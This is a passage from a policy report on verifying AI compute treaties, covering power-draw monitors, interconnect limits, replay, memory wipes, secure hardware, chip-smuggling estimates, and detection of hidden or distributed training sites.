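| Power measurement | Whether electricity use fits the declared work | A meter that the operator cannot alter |
| Connection limits | That racks exchange too little data to train a large model together efficiently | The limiting devices, and a complete map of the cables |
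| Network taps and replay | That a sample of results came from the declared program | The taps, and the computer that repeats the work |
| Memory wipes | That the chips have not kept a partly trained model | A complete list of the memory in each rack |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a sample of results came from the declared program, which stays secret | The proof software, and the records it refers to |
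| Secure hardware | Which program a chip ran, or how much it computed | Whoever designed and made the hardware |

### How training differs from inference

A training step has three stages. In the forward pass, the model produces an output. In the backward pass, the computer calculates a correction, called a gradient, for each weight. Then it updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

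Large training runs also use many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips, and the copies have to share their gradients. Copies that serve customers don't need to exchange data with each other. Training therefore tends to produce a regular rhythm in the power supply and heavy network traffic between racks.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because much of its computing is inference. A sensor cannot show whether an answer will go to a customer or into a later training step.

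### Power and activity records

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a relative of the H100. They took 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran one of 17 open models, or did non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. The most useful signal was the brief dip in power caused by the weight update.

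They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of them, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the dip raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

Chips report their own power use, temperature and activity, and classifiers can also identify workloads well from those readings. But the operator's software collects them, so a dishonest operator could invent readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore favour a sensor that the inspectors own, although this requires access to the building and probably someone on site to guard the equipment.

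*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns only the permitted work and flags everything else, whereas a classifier has to learn what training looks like. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, after a median of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, and the test covered only one chip and one small model, but false alarms could become a problem in a real data centre.

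The monitor also needs a recording of the permitted work and nothing else. If the recording includes training, the monitor may fail to flag training later. Kimpson wants inspectors to supervise the recording and keep testing the monitor with work they know it should flag. Even a genuine alarm would show only that a chip did something undeclared, which might have an innocent explanation.

A power meter for the whole building is easier to install than one on every chip. It can reveal training because thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results together, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm as it drifts. From five minutes of data, at only two readings a second, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

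The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a day the program still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get the same result. These results are encouraging for such a cheap instrument, but the power data came from a simulation, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

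### Why power cannot measure the amount of computing

The same three researchers found that power is a much worse guide to how much a machine has computed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), they measured the energy an Nvidia A100 used for one operation, which ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. The same electricity reading can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

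They call the largest amount of hidden work that a meter cannot rule out β. A β of 1 equals everything the machine could do in the declared number format over the whole period. β is the smaller of two quantities:

spare energy = h × (r₁ − r₀) / r + b

spare machine time = (1 − h) × γ

| Symbol | Meaning | Measured or published value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses | 0.42 in the worst case |
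| r₁, r₀ | Most and least energy that a declared operation might take | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| r | Least energy that a hidden operation might take | 0.51 picojoules |
| b | Allowance for uncertainty about the machine's background power use | 0.26 |
| γ | Speed of hidden work relative to declared work | 2 |

With these values, the spare energy is 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16, and the spare machine time is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. So inspectors relying on the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work might use a faster number format. It is an upper limit, since a single machine may not be able to reach all the worst values at once. In Kimpson and colleagues' trials, hidden work reached 41 per cent.

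The limit falls to about 6 per cent if inspectors rerun the declared work, know the chip's clock speed, and can make some further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's background power use. But inspectors can't readily read the clock speed without trusting the operator, and if they don't know it, rerunning the work leaves the limit near 100 per cent. A power meter is therefore useful for spotting the rhythm of training but can't measure FLOP.

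### Limits on connections between racks

Inspectors could make training impractical, instead of watching for it, by restricting how fast racks exchange data. Training requires much faster exchange than serving customers does, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) illustrate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. To train it, a group of chips would have to send and receive about 1.34 terabytes of gradients, at two bytes per weight, at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, that comes to more than 200 gigabytes a second. If 72 chips each produce 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for customers, at two bytes a token, they send only 1.4 megabytes a second in total.

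A test of the idea used four A100 chips in two linked machines. Training produced about 100,000 times as much traffic between the machines as answering text requests. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, peaking at about 0.7. A training method designed to communicate rarely cut total traffic a hundredfold, but its occasional bursts still stood out.

The software took little effort to build, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a company could install it in a couple of person-weeks. It records only the volume of traffic, not its content, so it reveals few secrets. But it runs on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". A treaty would need separate, protected hardware, which the engineering firm Amodo Design has begun to prototype. Inspectors would also have to allow for the burst of traffic when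 an operator loads a model, and the traffic limit doesn't stop a group of chips from training a small model among themselves.

The AI Futures Project hopes that as little as 0.1 per cent of the world's AI compute would escape monitoring. In that case, making training on the monitored chips more than a thousand times slower would achieve little, because at that point those chips together would be about as useful to a cheat as the hidden ones.

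At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send the gradients of a trillion-weight model, even at one byte per weight. A training step that normally takes ten seconds would take about 10,000 times longer, which easily meets the target. But a crude extrapolation from a 72-billion-weight model, trained with a method that communicates rarely, suggests a slowdown of only tenfold. Nobody has shown that such methods work for a frontier model spread over thousands of racks, so the true slowdown could be anywhere between these two figures. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning, which may need less communication.

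### Recorded traffic and replay

Unlike connection limits, a network tap records what the data contains. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a design in which the inspectors receive only signed hashes of the traffic, like the hashes of weights in Shavit's scheme, and the operator keeps the data itself. The inspectors later pick some records at random, and the operator has to put the originals into a secure computer. That computer can check them against the hashes, then run the declared model on the same input and compare the outputs. Repeating work to check it is called replay.

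Replay would cost far too much if inspectors had to repeat everything. If they check a random fraction q of all tasks, the chance that k false tasks all pass is:

(1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose the replay computer has 1 per cent of the data centre's capacity, and repeating a task takes ten times as much computing as the original because the program suits different chips. Inspectors can then check one task in a thousand, so q is 0.001:

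| False tasks | Chance that all of them pass |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,302 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

Inspectors would almost certainly catch at least one of 10,000 false tasks in a data centre that handles 100 million requests a day, even though those tasks would be only 0.01 per cent of the day's work. The 1 per cent and the factor of ten are illustrative assumptions.

The calculation works only if the operator commits to its records before learning which ones the inspectors will choose. Tasks must also have a maximum size, since a single false task could otherwise hide a great deal of work. And each check must reliably expose a false task. If checks succeeded only half the time, the operator could run about twice as many false tasks with the same chance of being caught.

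That last condition is hard to meet because, as in proof of learning, repeated work may not match the original exactly. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the chip and the order of the operations. If inspectors accept near matches, a dishonest operator can alter its outputs within that margin. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced inference exactly and used software to imitate several types of Nvidia chip, so the replay computer doesn't need the same hardware as the operator's. The operator wouldn't have to use slower settings, but would have to record extra details about how it ran each request.

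Replay of training is less exact so far. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that repeats blocks of training inside secure hardware and accepts any result within a set tolerance. Exact replay requires every part of the software to behave predictably, so a single update could prevent it. Maintaining exact replay across a whole company would be much harder than demonstrating it for one model.

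A tap's usefulness also depends on its position. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world. This would make it hard to send out the results of secret work, but would not directly prevent it. Adding taps between the racks could reveal some of what happens inside, but would require more equipment and produce more data.

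### Deciding whether a program is training

A perfect replay shows which program produced an output, but someone still has to decide whether that program was training a model. No automatic test can classify every possible program correctly, and inspectors who read the code would see the company's methods. Plan A proposes a list of approved models and inference programs, so that inspectors only have to use replay to confirm that the output came from something on the list.

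The two sides also have to agree on who supplies the replay computer. If the inspectors do, they can be sure what it runs, but the operator may fear that it will leak secrets. A very slow outgoing connection would protect the model's weights, since sending a trillion of them at 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years. But it could still leak shorter secrets, which might include a useful training trick or a customer's private message.

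The operator's secrets are safer if it supplies the computer, but inspectors then can't see the program and would have to rely on outward features such as the size of the input. Reuter and colleagues have proposed a rule based on these features, called compartmentalisation. The operator would have to be able to reproduce every output from a fixed model, using a small input and a limited amount of computing. A million tokens of text take up about 2 megabytes, so training on a trillion tokens would need about a million times more input than a 2-megabyte limit allows. An operator could try to divide the training into small tasks, but each task would then have to pass on the partly trained model, which can take up 10 to 20 terabytes. The rule looks promising because training needs so much more data than the limit allows, but it is still unclear whether the rule covers every kind of training.

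Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides build and inspect a separate data centre, which would run the checks and release only the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system designed to avoid any chip that both sides must trust. The system separates the powerful machines that repeat the work from small, simple devices that handle the hashes and compare results. Each side could then concentrate its security checks on the simple devices.

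Reinforcement learning remains a problem for all these designs. An approved model could generate attempts at tasks as part of its permitted work, and a much smaller hidden cluster could train on them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that existing prototypes are loose enough for developers to work around. It suggests that stricter measures could probably delay developers by at least a year if governments acted early enough. One such measure would require operators to account for more than 95 per cent of their computing.

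### Memory wipes

If racks can exchange only a little data, a developer might train on each one separately for a long time and combine the results occasionally. Regular memory wipes would interrupt this by erasing each rack's training progress. The operator would then reload an approved model.

Inspectors need proof that the wipe was complete. One method is to fill the memory with data that the machine can return only if it has stored it, then demand randomly chosen pieces within a time limit. A machine that had kept something else would not have room for all the data, so it would fail to answer in time.

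In an initial test, Amodo Design took about 24 hours to wipe a rack this way, and more than 100 terabytes of storage apparently remained unwiped. Most of the difficulty comes from storage drives, which have spare areas that ordinary software cannot reach. Keeping the drives outside the racks might cut the time to about 43 minutes.

If a rack needed a 24-hour wipe after every day of work, it would lose half its capacity, while a 43-minute wipe would take up about 3 per cent. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping every few minutes, to erase a new version of a model before the developer can finish copying it to other machines. Even the faster estimate of 43 minutes is much too slow for that.

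### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An operator could use one to prove, without showing anyone the weights, that an approved model produced an answer. This would avoid the argument over who supplies the replay computer.

The usual objection is that proofs take too much computation. In one experiment with very small models, proving a single output token took over a million times as long as computing it. Sampling helps here too. At that ratio, an operator that set aside 0.1 per cent of its capacity for proofs could prove one token in a billion. Inspectors would choose which tokens to prove after the operator had committed to its records.

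With q equal to one in a billion, there is a 37 per cent chance that a billion false tokens would all pass. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much hidden information could leave a rack with each token. One estimate is about 30 kilobytes, or 30 terabytes for a billion tokens. That is enough to hold a trillion-weight model many times over, so the proofs would not be sufficient without connection limits.

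The overhead could also be higher than a million to one. Some specialists say that each proof would have to cover all the text before the token, which could multiply the overhead by another 10,000. Others think that hashes of the earlier steps would make this unnecessary. Mistakes in proof software have also sometimes allowed people to prove false statements. For now, the proofs are better suited to replacing replay later than to starting a scheme soon.

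### Secure hardware

The chips themselves could also store evidence of what they compute. Some already have a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or change it. The H100 has one, along with the firmware checks that Shavit's scheme would use.

These features exist mainly to protect customers who rent computers, and a state that owns the chip is a much more capable opponent. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's older version, and that the versions on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, which frontier training requires. Both sides would also have to trust the manufacturer, and China might reasonably worry that an American company could help the US government forge reports.

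A guarantee processor would attach receipts to an AI chip's results. It would sit beside the chip in a sealed case, inspect everything going in and out, and destroy its secret keys if someone opened the case. Its design could be public, so that both sides could examine it. But a flaw in that one processor could undermine the whole check. Nobody has established how much the processor would slow the chip down.

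Another option is to build meters into the AI chip. One design uses 10,000 small security blocks that would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. Each would allow a set amount of computing before it needed a new authorisation. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but its designers made them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner.

Ansari judges that none of these is ready to serve as evidence between states. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to become widespread. Once every new chip had them, if the total stock of computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, chips without them would make up about 15 per cent of the total after two years and 2 per cent after four.

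### Using several checks together

Inspectors could combine methods so that a violation goes undetected only if all of them miss it. If the building's power meter missed 13 per cent of disguised runs and replay missed 10 per cent, both would miss only 1.3 per cent, provided their failures were independent. They might not be, because someone who controls the building could interfere with several devices at once. This is a good reason to rely on people as well, since an engineer can report a violation even if every sensor has failed.

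Most of the equipment is still at an early stage. Amodo Design assessed 17 engineering tasks needed for Plan A's taps and replay and listed only four as active, according to *Fides*, an open-source project that is testing a network tap in software. Baker and colleagues recommend that companies begin with voluntary pilots, and that independent teams try to defeat the equipment before any state has to rely on it.

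## How much computing power could escape the system?

Power meters, network taps and random inspections work only on chips that inspectors know about, and a company or state could try to hide some chips from them. The best evidence of how many might escape monitoring comes from American export controls, which smugglers have evaded for years to supply buyers in China.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

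Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock of AI chips and roughly a third of the computing power in China. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI made one estimate from the chips that go missing outside China and another from dealers' sales inside it.

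The estimate of missing chips starts from cases that prosecutors or journalists described in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90 per cent of that comes from two cases, which involve the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, so the total needs a discount. It also needs a large increase for smuggling that nobody noticed. A simplified version, with illustrative discounts for the two big cases, goes:

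- Three-quarters of the 141,000 H100-equivalents in the Supermicro case is 106,000.
- Half of the 111,000 in the Megaspeed case is 55,000.
- All the other cases add 30,000, which makes 191,000.
- If 80 per cent of that is accurate, 153,000 remain.
- If only a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, the true total is 153,000 / 0.25, or about 610,000.

Epoch AI used ranges instead of single values, drew from them at random many times, and got a median of 530,000.

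Epoch AI's estimate based on dealers' sales was 700,000 chips. Reporters had found dozens of dealers in China, where selling the chips is legal. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger sales during a few months of 2025, when the United States blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, and added about a fifth for chips that buyers imported without a dealer.

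The two results agree fairly well, although some of the same chips probably appear in both. The weakest number is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and chip smuggling may be easier or harder to discover than either. The calculation above would give 1.5 million if the share were 10 per cent and 190,000 if it were 80 per cent.

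Other estimates are similar but are not independent checks. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk started from that figure and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI took much of its method for dealers from CNAS.

### What prosecutors allege and what courts have established

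In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which describes itself as a victim.

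Sun's plea establishes that there was a conspiracy, but not that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. The indictment traces servers worth $510 million to China in April and May 2025. It also says that Sun helped set up dummy servers to deceive an American inspector in December 2025, after the real ones had gone. An inspector who only counted boxes could have missed the substitution, which is a good reason to check serial numbers and the chips' electronic signatures.

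Courts have resolved some smaller cases. The Houston company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025, and the authorities seized $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash (MLex, *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, 2025). Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips in that case. In June 2026, a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026).

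Other cases are still allegations. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips. On 1 October, Greg Lui, who owns a Californian computer company, was arrested over servers worth more than $300 million. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that he allegedly sent them through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork in 2023 and 2024. If the charges are true, his customers had the chips for about two years before his arrest, many times longer than a 100-day training run.

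Nvidia disputes that smuggling is a practical way to build large AI systems. Its spokesman John Rizzo said that data centres are so complex that smuggling is "extremely difficult and risky", and that Nvidia does not repair restricted products (Maruccia 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). After Lui's arrest the company called smuggling "a losing proposition", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Nvidia did not say how many chips are smuggled in either statement, and it has a commercial interest in avoiding tighter controls. But the lack of repairs does make it harder to keep a large cluster running.

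### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case is the largest in which nobody has yet faced charges. The company began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese games business and spent nearly $5 billion on Nvidia hardware in three years. Chips worth nearly $2 billion went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China over the internet. Such rentals were legal, according to International Business Times' *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia*, which takes these figures from The New York Times.

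Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling largely because two counts of its chips differ. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, and its calculation allows for the chance that none were. Most of them seem to be Blackwell chips, which are faster than the H100. If all 50,000 were in one place, they would have more than half the computing power that Grok 4's training run needed.

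The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June it visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the joint statement announces no charges against the company, as Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out.

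Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. ETV Bharat's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left In 2025 As Company Conducts Internal Probe* (2026) reports that Singapore's authorities suspected Alice Huang of playing down her role in the company but found insufficient evidence that she had committed a crime. The authorities were still investigating Megaspeed and six people in mid-November 2026, according to NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026).

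Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026. Days earlier he had told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and news reports linked him to Alice Huang, who is not a relative. Some American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. The Justice Department has reached no conclusion, and China rejects the claim. Mint's *Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no reason for his departure. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens* cites a Semafor report that there was no indication prosecutors would seek to charge him or the company. His resignation is therefore not evidence that anyone smuggled Megaspeed's chips.

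Renting chips abroad is another way around export controls, and none of the smuggling estimates includes it. A registry could show the rented chips in the right place while a Chinese company trained a model on them. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced a rule that requires a licence when a chip supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is the combined rated speed of about 750 H100s. The rule helps only if suppliers and cloud companies find out who their customers are.

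### How much could a state divert in secret?

Smugglers supply many separate buyers, but a state breaking a treaty would want to bring its chips together for one project. The AI Futures Project has proposed Plan A, under which the United States and China would regulate AI jointly. It estimates that China could get chips for such a project equal to 0.1 to 1.4 per cent (80 per cent interval) of the world's AI computing power at the start of the deal.

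The estimate assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation, and that China's effort is also competent and begins a year before the deal. It estimates what China could get away with, without predicting that China would try. The group calls its modelling a best guess and says that its members had different intuitions about it.

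If China owned 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power when the deal began, diverting 0.1 per cent of the world total would mean hiding 2 per cent of China's chips, and diverting 1.4 per cent would mean hiding 28 per cent. Inspectors could mistake the smaller diversion for ordinary losses and bad record-keeping, but the larger one would require falsifying records on a large scale or using factories that inspectors had never counted.

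In the scenario itself, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million:

500,000 / 200,000,000 = 0.25 per cent

This is on the low side of the group's estimates. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.75 per cent of the same stock, before accounting for the chance that someone would later discover the project.

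Smuggling to China has already exceeded the group's range. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3 per cent of the world's stock, more than twice the range's upper limit. Public allegations cover at most 282,000 of them, so about 380,000, or 1.7 per cent of the stock, had attracted no public allegation. That suggests the range is too low if enforcement is as weak as it was in 2024 and 2025, but Plan A assumes much stronger enforcement, with a registry and inspectors inside China. A state would also have to collect smuggled chips from their many owners before it could use them for one project.

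### What could 500,000 hidden chips do?

At 30 per cent of their peak speed, 500,000 H100s could perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, enough for two or three training runs the size of Grok 4's. In a year they could do about nine. The project could therefore produce a model that would have been at the frontier in 2025, and probably a much better one, because algorithms will have improved by 2029.

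Keeping the chips running would take a lot of work. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days when it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s (cited in Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). At that rate, 500,000 chips would have a failure about every six minutes. Not every failure destroys a chip, but the project would have to find spare parts and skilled staff without the manufacturer's help.

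The more important comparison is with developers who obey the agreement. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, so the hidden project has 0.5% as much computing power for research and development as those developers combined. If it had to discover its own algorithms, it would probably fall far behind, because it could run far fewer experiments.

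Leaked algorithms would help a hidden project catch up. Suppose the project learns of every improvement, and a model needs 200 times as much computing power as the project can supply. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the project could train that model after 4.8 years. At tenfold a year the wait would be 2.3 years, and at twentyfold 1.8 years. The leading developers would have more advanced models by then, but their lead would not help much if the hidden project's model is dangerous no matter when it is trained.

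Plan A makes such leaks more likely because it requires developers to share their research openly. This is meant to reassure governments that nobody is racing ahead, but a hidden project could read the research too. The AI Futures Project wants most progress to come from more computing power, which a hidden project can't copy. It would also favour algorithmic improvements that are hard to transfer, such as large collections of training tasks and software designed for particular chips. Whether regulators could steer research so precisely is uncertain.

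A stolen model would help even more, because the thief could skip the training. If each copy needed 50 chips, 500,000 chips could run 10,000 copies, each handling many requests at once. The copies could write software, look for security flaws or do AI research. Lohn (2026) argued in testimony to a US congressional commission on China that China had growing reasons to steal AI technology, because leading models now gave their users an advantage in cyber operations. Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so China would have to steal it even to learn what it could do.

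The 0.25 per cent figure is therefore reassuring only if companies also protect their model weights. A hidden project with a stolen model would start level with the leading companies and then fall behind as they trained new models, unless it could steal those too.

### Can scattered chips replace a large site?

A hidden project would be harder to spot if it didn't need a large data centre. But groups of chips training one model normally have to share their gradients after every step. Sending the gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection would take about 30 hours, while a whole step in a data centre might take ten seconds.

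Researchers have found ways to train a model across separate groups of chips with much less communication between them. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average their results. The groups can also compress the data they send. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the averaged model improves less per operation than a model trained in a single cluster.

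The largest model that anyone has publicly trained this way is Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion weights. Its developers trained it over the internet using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. The chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing rather than waiting for data. Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and used much less training data.

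Linking large data centres, rather than small ones, would hide very little. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, who judged that developers could train one model across 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 km of fibre. This could ease the strain on local power grids, but each site would still draw more than 400 megawatts, for a total of 10 gigawatts.

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, instead asks what a developer could achieve with sites that each have the computing power of at most 16 H100s, the limit above which his colleagues' proposed treaty would require registration. His model estimates the useful computing in two steps:

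C_local = C_raw × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_raw is the number of operations that the chips perform. The efficiency factor η accounts for the losses from infrequent and compressed communication, so C_local is the equivalent amount of computing in a single cluster. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies of the model that have drifted apart. The factor χ accounts for model size, because small sites can hold only a fairly small model, and training a small model on an enormous amount of data gives a worse result than spending the same computing on a larger one. C_quality is the amount of computing that a well-planned training run in one cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

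| C_local, in FLOP | Comparable run or rule | Sites | η | C_quality, in FLOP | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | MIRI's proposed ban (10²⁴) | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 3.4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 60% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.3 million |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's threshold | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 101 | 26% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | $91 million |
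| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | California's threshold | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The 625 sites in the Llama row each have more chips than sites in the other rows, but the chips are slower. Efficiency is higher in the last row because groups of sites share one larger model, so there are fewer copies to average.

Rahman concludes that scattered chips could cross every existing or proposed threshold and produce models as capable as the current frontier. His figures support the claim about thresholds much better than the one about the frontier. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs more than a hundred times as much as one of 10²⁵, but the equivalent amount of ordinary training (C_quality) only triples. The larger run costs $3.8 billion and produces a model equivalent to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training, which is the amount used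 for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 4 per cent of the amount used for Grok 4. Better algorithms would make the new model stronger than GPT-4, but developers with large data centres have those algorithms too.

Rahman replies that C_quality is too harsh on small models, because developers often choose to train them for longer than the ideal. A small model costs less to run, and the savings can cover the extra training. This is a fair point about moderate overtraining, but the model in the last row gets 51 times the ideal amount of data for its size, and there may not be enough good data for that.

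The time allowed also affects the cost. Rahman gives the developer about two years, based on a formula for the longest run worth doing:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

A training run longer than T makes no sense, because one that started later with better technology and more money would overtake it. Current annual growth rates are 1.37-fold for hardware, threefold for software and 3.5-fold for investment. Their natural logarithms add up to 2.67, and T is one divided by that sum, which is 0.375 years, or about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would cut annual growth to 6 per cent for hardware, 50 per cent for software and 3 per cent for investment, which makes T just over two years. A treaty that slowed AI would therefore give cheats a reason to train for longer with fewer chips. If they had only six months, they would need at least four times as many chips for the same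 result, since efficiency tends to fall as they add chips.

These estimates go well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. He considers the costs most uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. Covenant-72B did better than he had originally assumed, so his estimates may be too pessimistic about distributed training at moderate scale.

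The estimates for low thresholds involve the least extrapolation and are the most worrying for regulators. Two small sites and $1.6 million would be enough to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but no number of small sites in the table comes close to the computing power used to train Grok 4. Distributed training therefore does little to weaken a rule aimed at the largest runs, but it does much more to weaken one aimed at a fixed capability, because governments would have to keep lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improved.

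### How could anyone find a hidden site?

Satellite images and power data work best for detecting large sites. A site with 500,000 H100s would draw more than 600 megawatts before cooling, based on Sastry and colleagues' figures for a big cluster. It would need as much electricity as a power station supplies, along with substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A site with 16 H100s would draw about 20 kilowatts, too little to stand out from ordinary businesses.

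Between these extremes, a site with 5,000 chips would draw about 6 megawatts. Its power use could look like that of a small factory or an ordinary data centre, so power records could help inspectors choose where to look but wouldn't prove what a site was. Inspectors would also need the grid operator's cooperation, which they would be unlikely to get if the state was hiding its own project. Satellite searches can miss even sites that nobody is hiding. The large data centres that Epoch AI had located by March 2026 held only 26 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

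Rahman rates six ways of detecting or preventing training on scattered chips. The ratings are his judgements:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
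| Limit on memory in unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

He rejects both internet measures because a distributed training run could use less data than an average American household connection can carry, and slowing down everyone's internet would be politically impossible. A registry is more promising because distributed training wastes computing power, so a developer who cheats needs more chips than an honest one and has more purchases to hide.

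Whistleblowers also become more useful as a project grows. Suppose that each site has one employee who understands what is going on, and that each of these n people has an independent chance p of reporting it within a year. The chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

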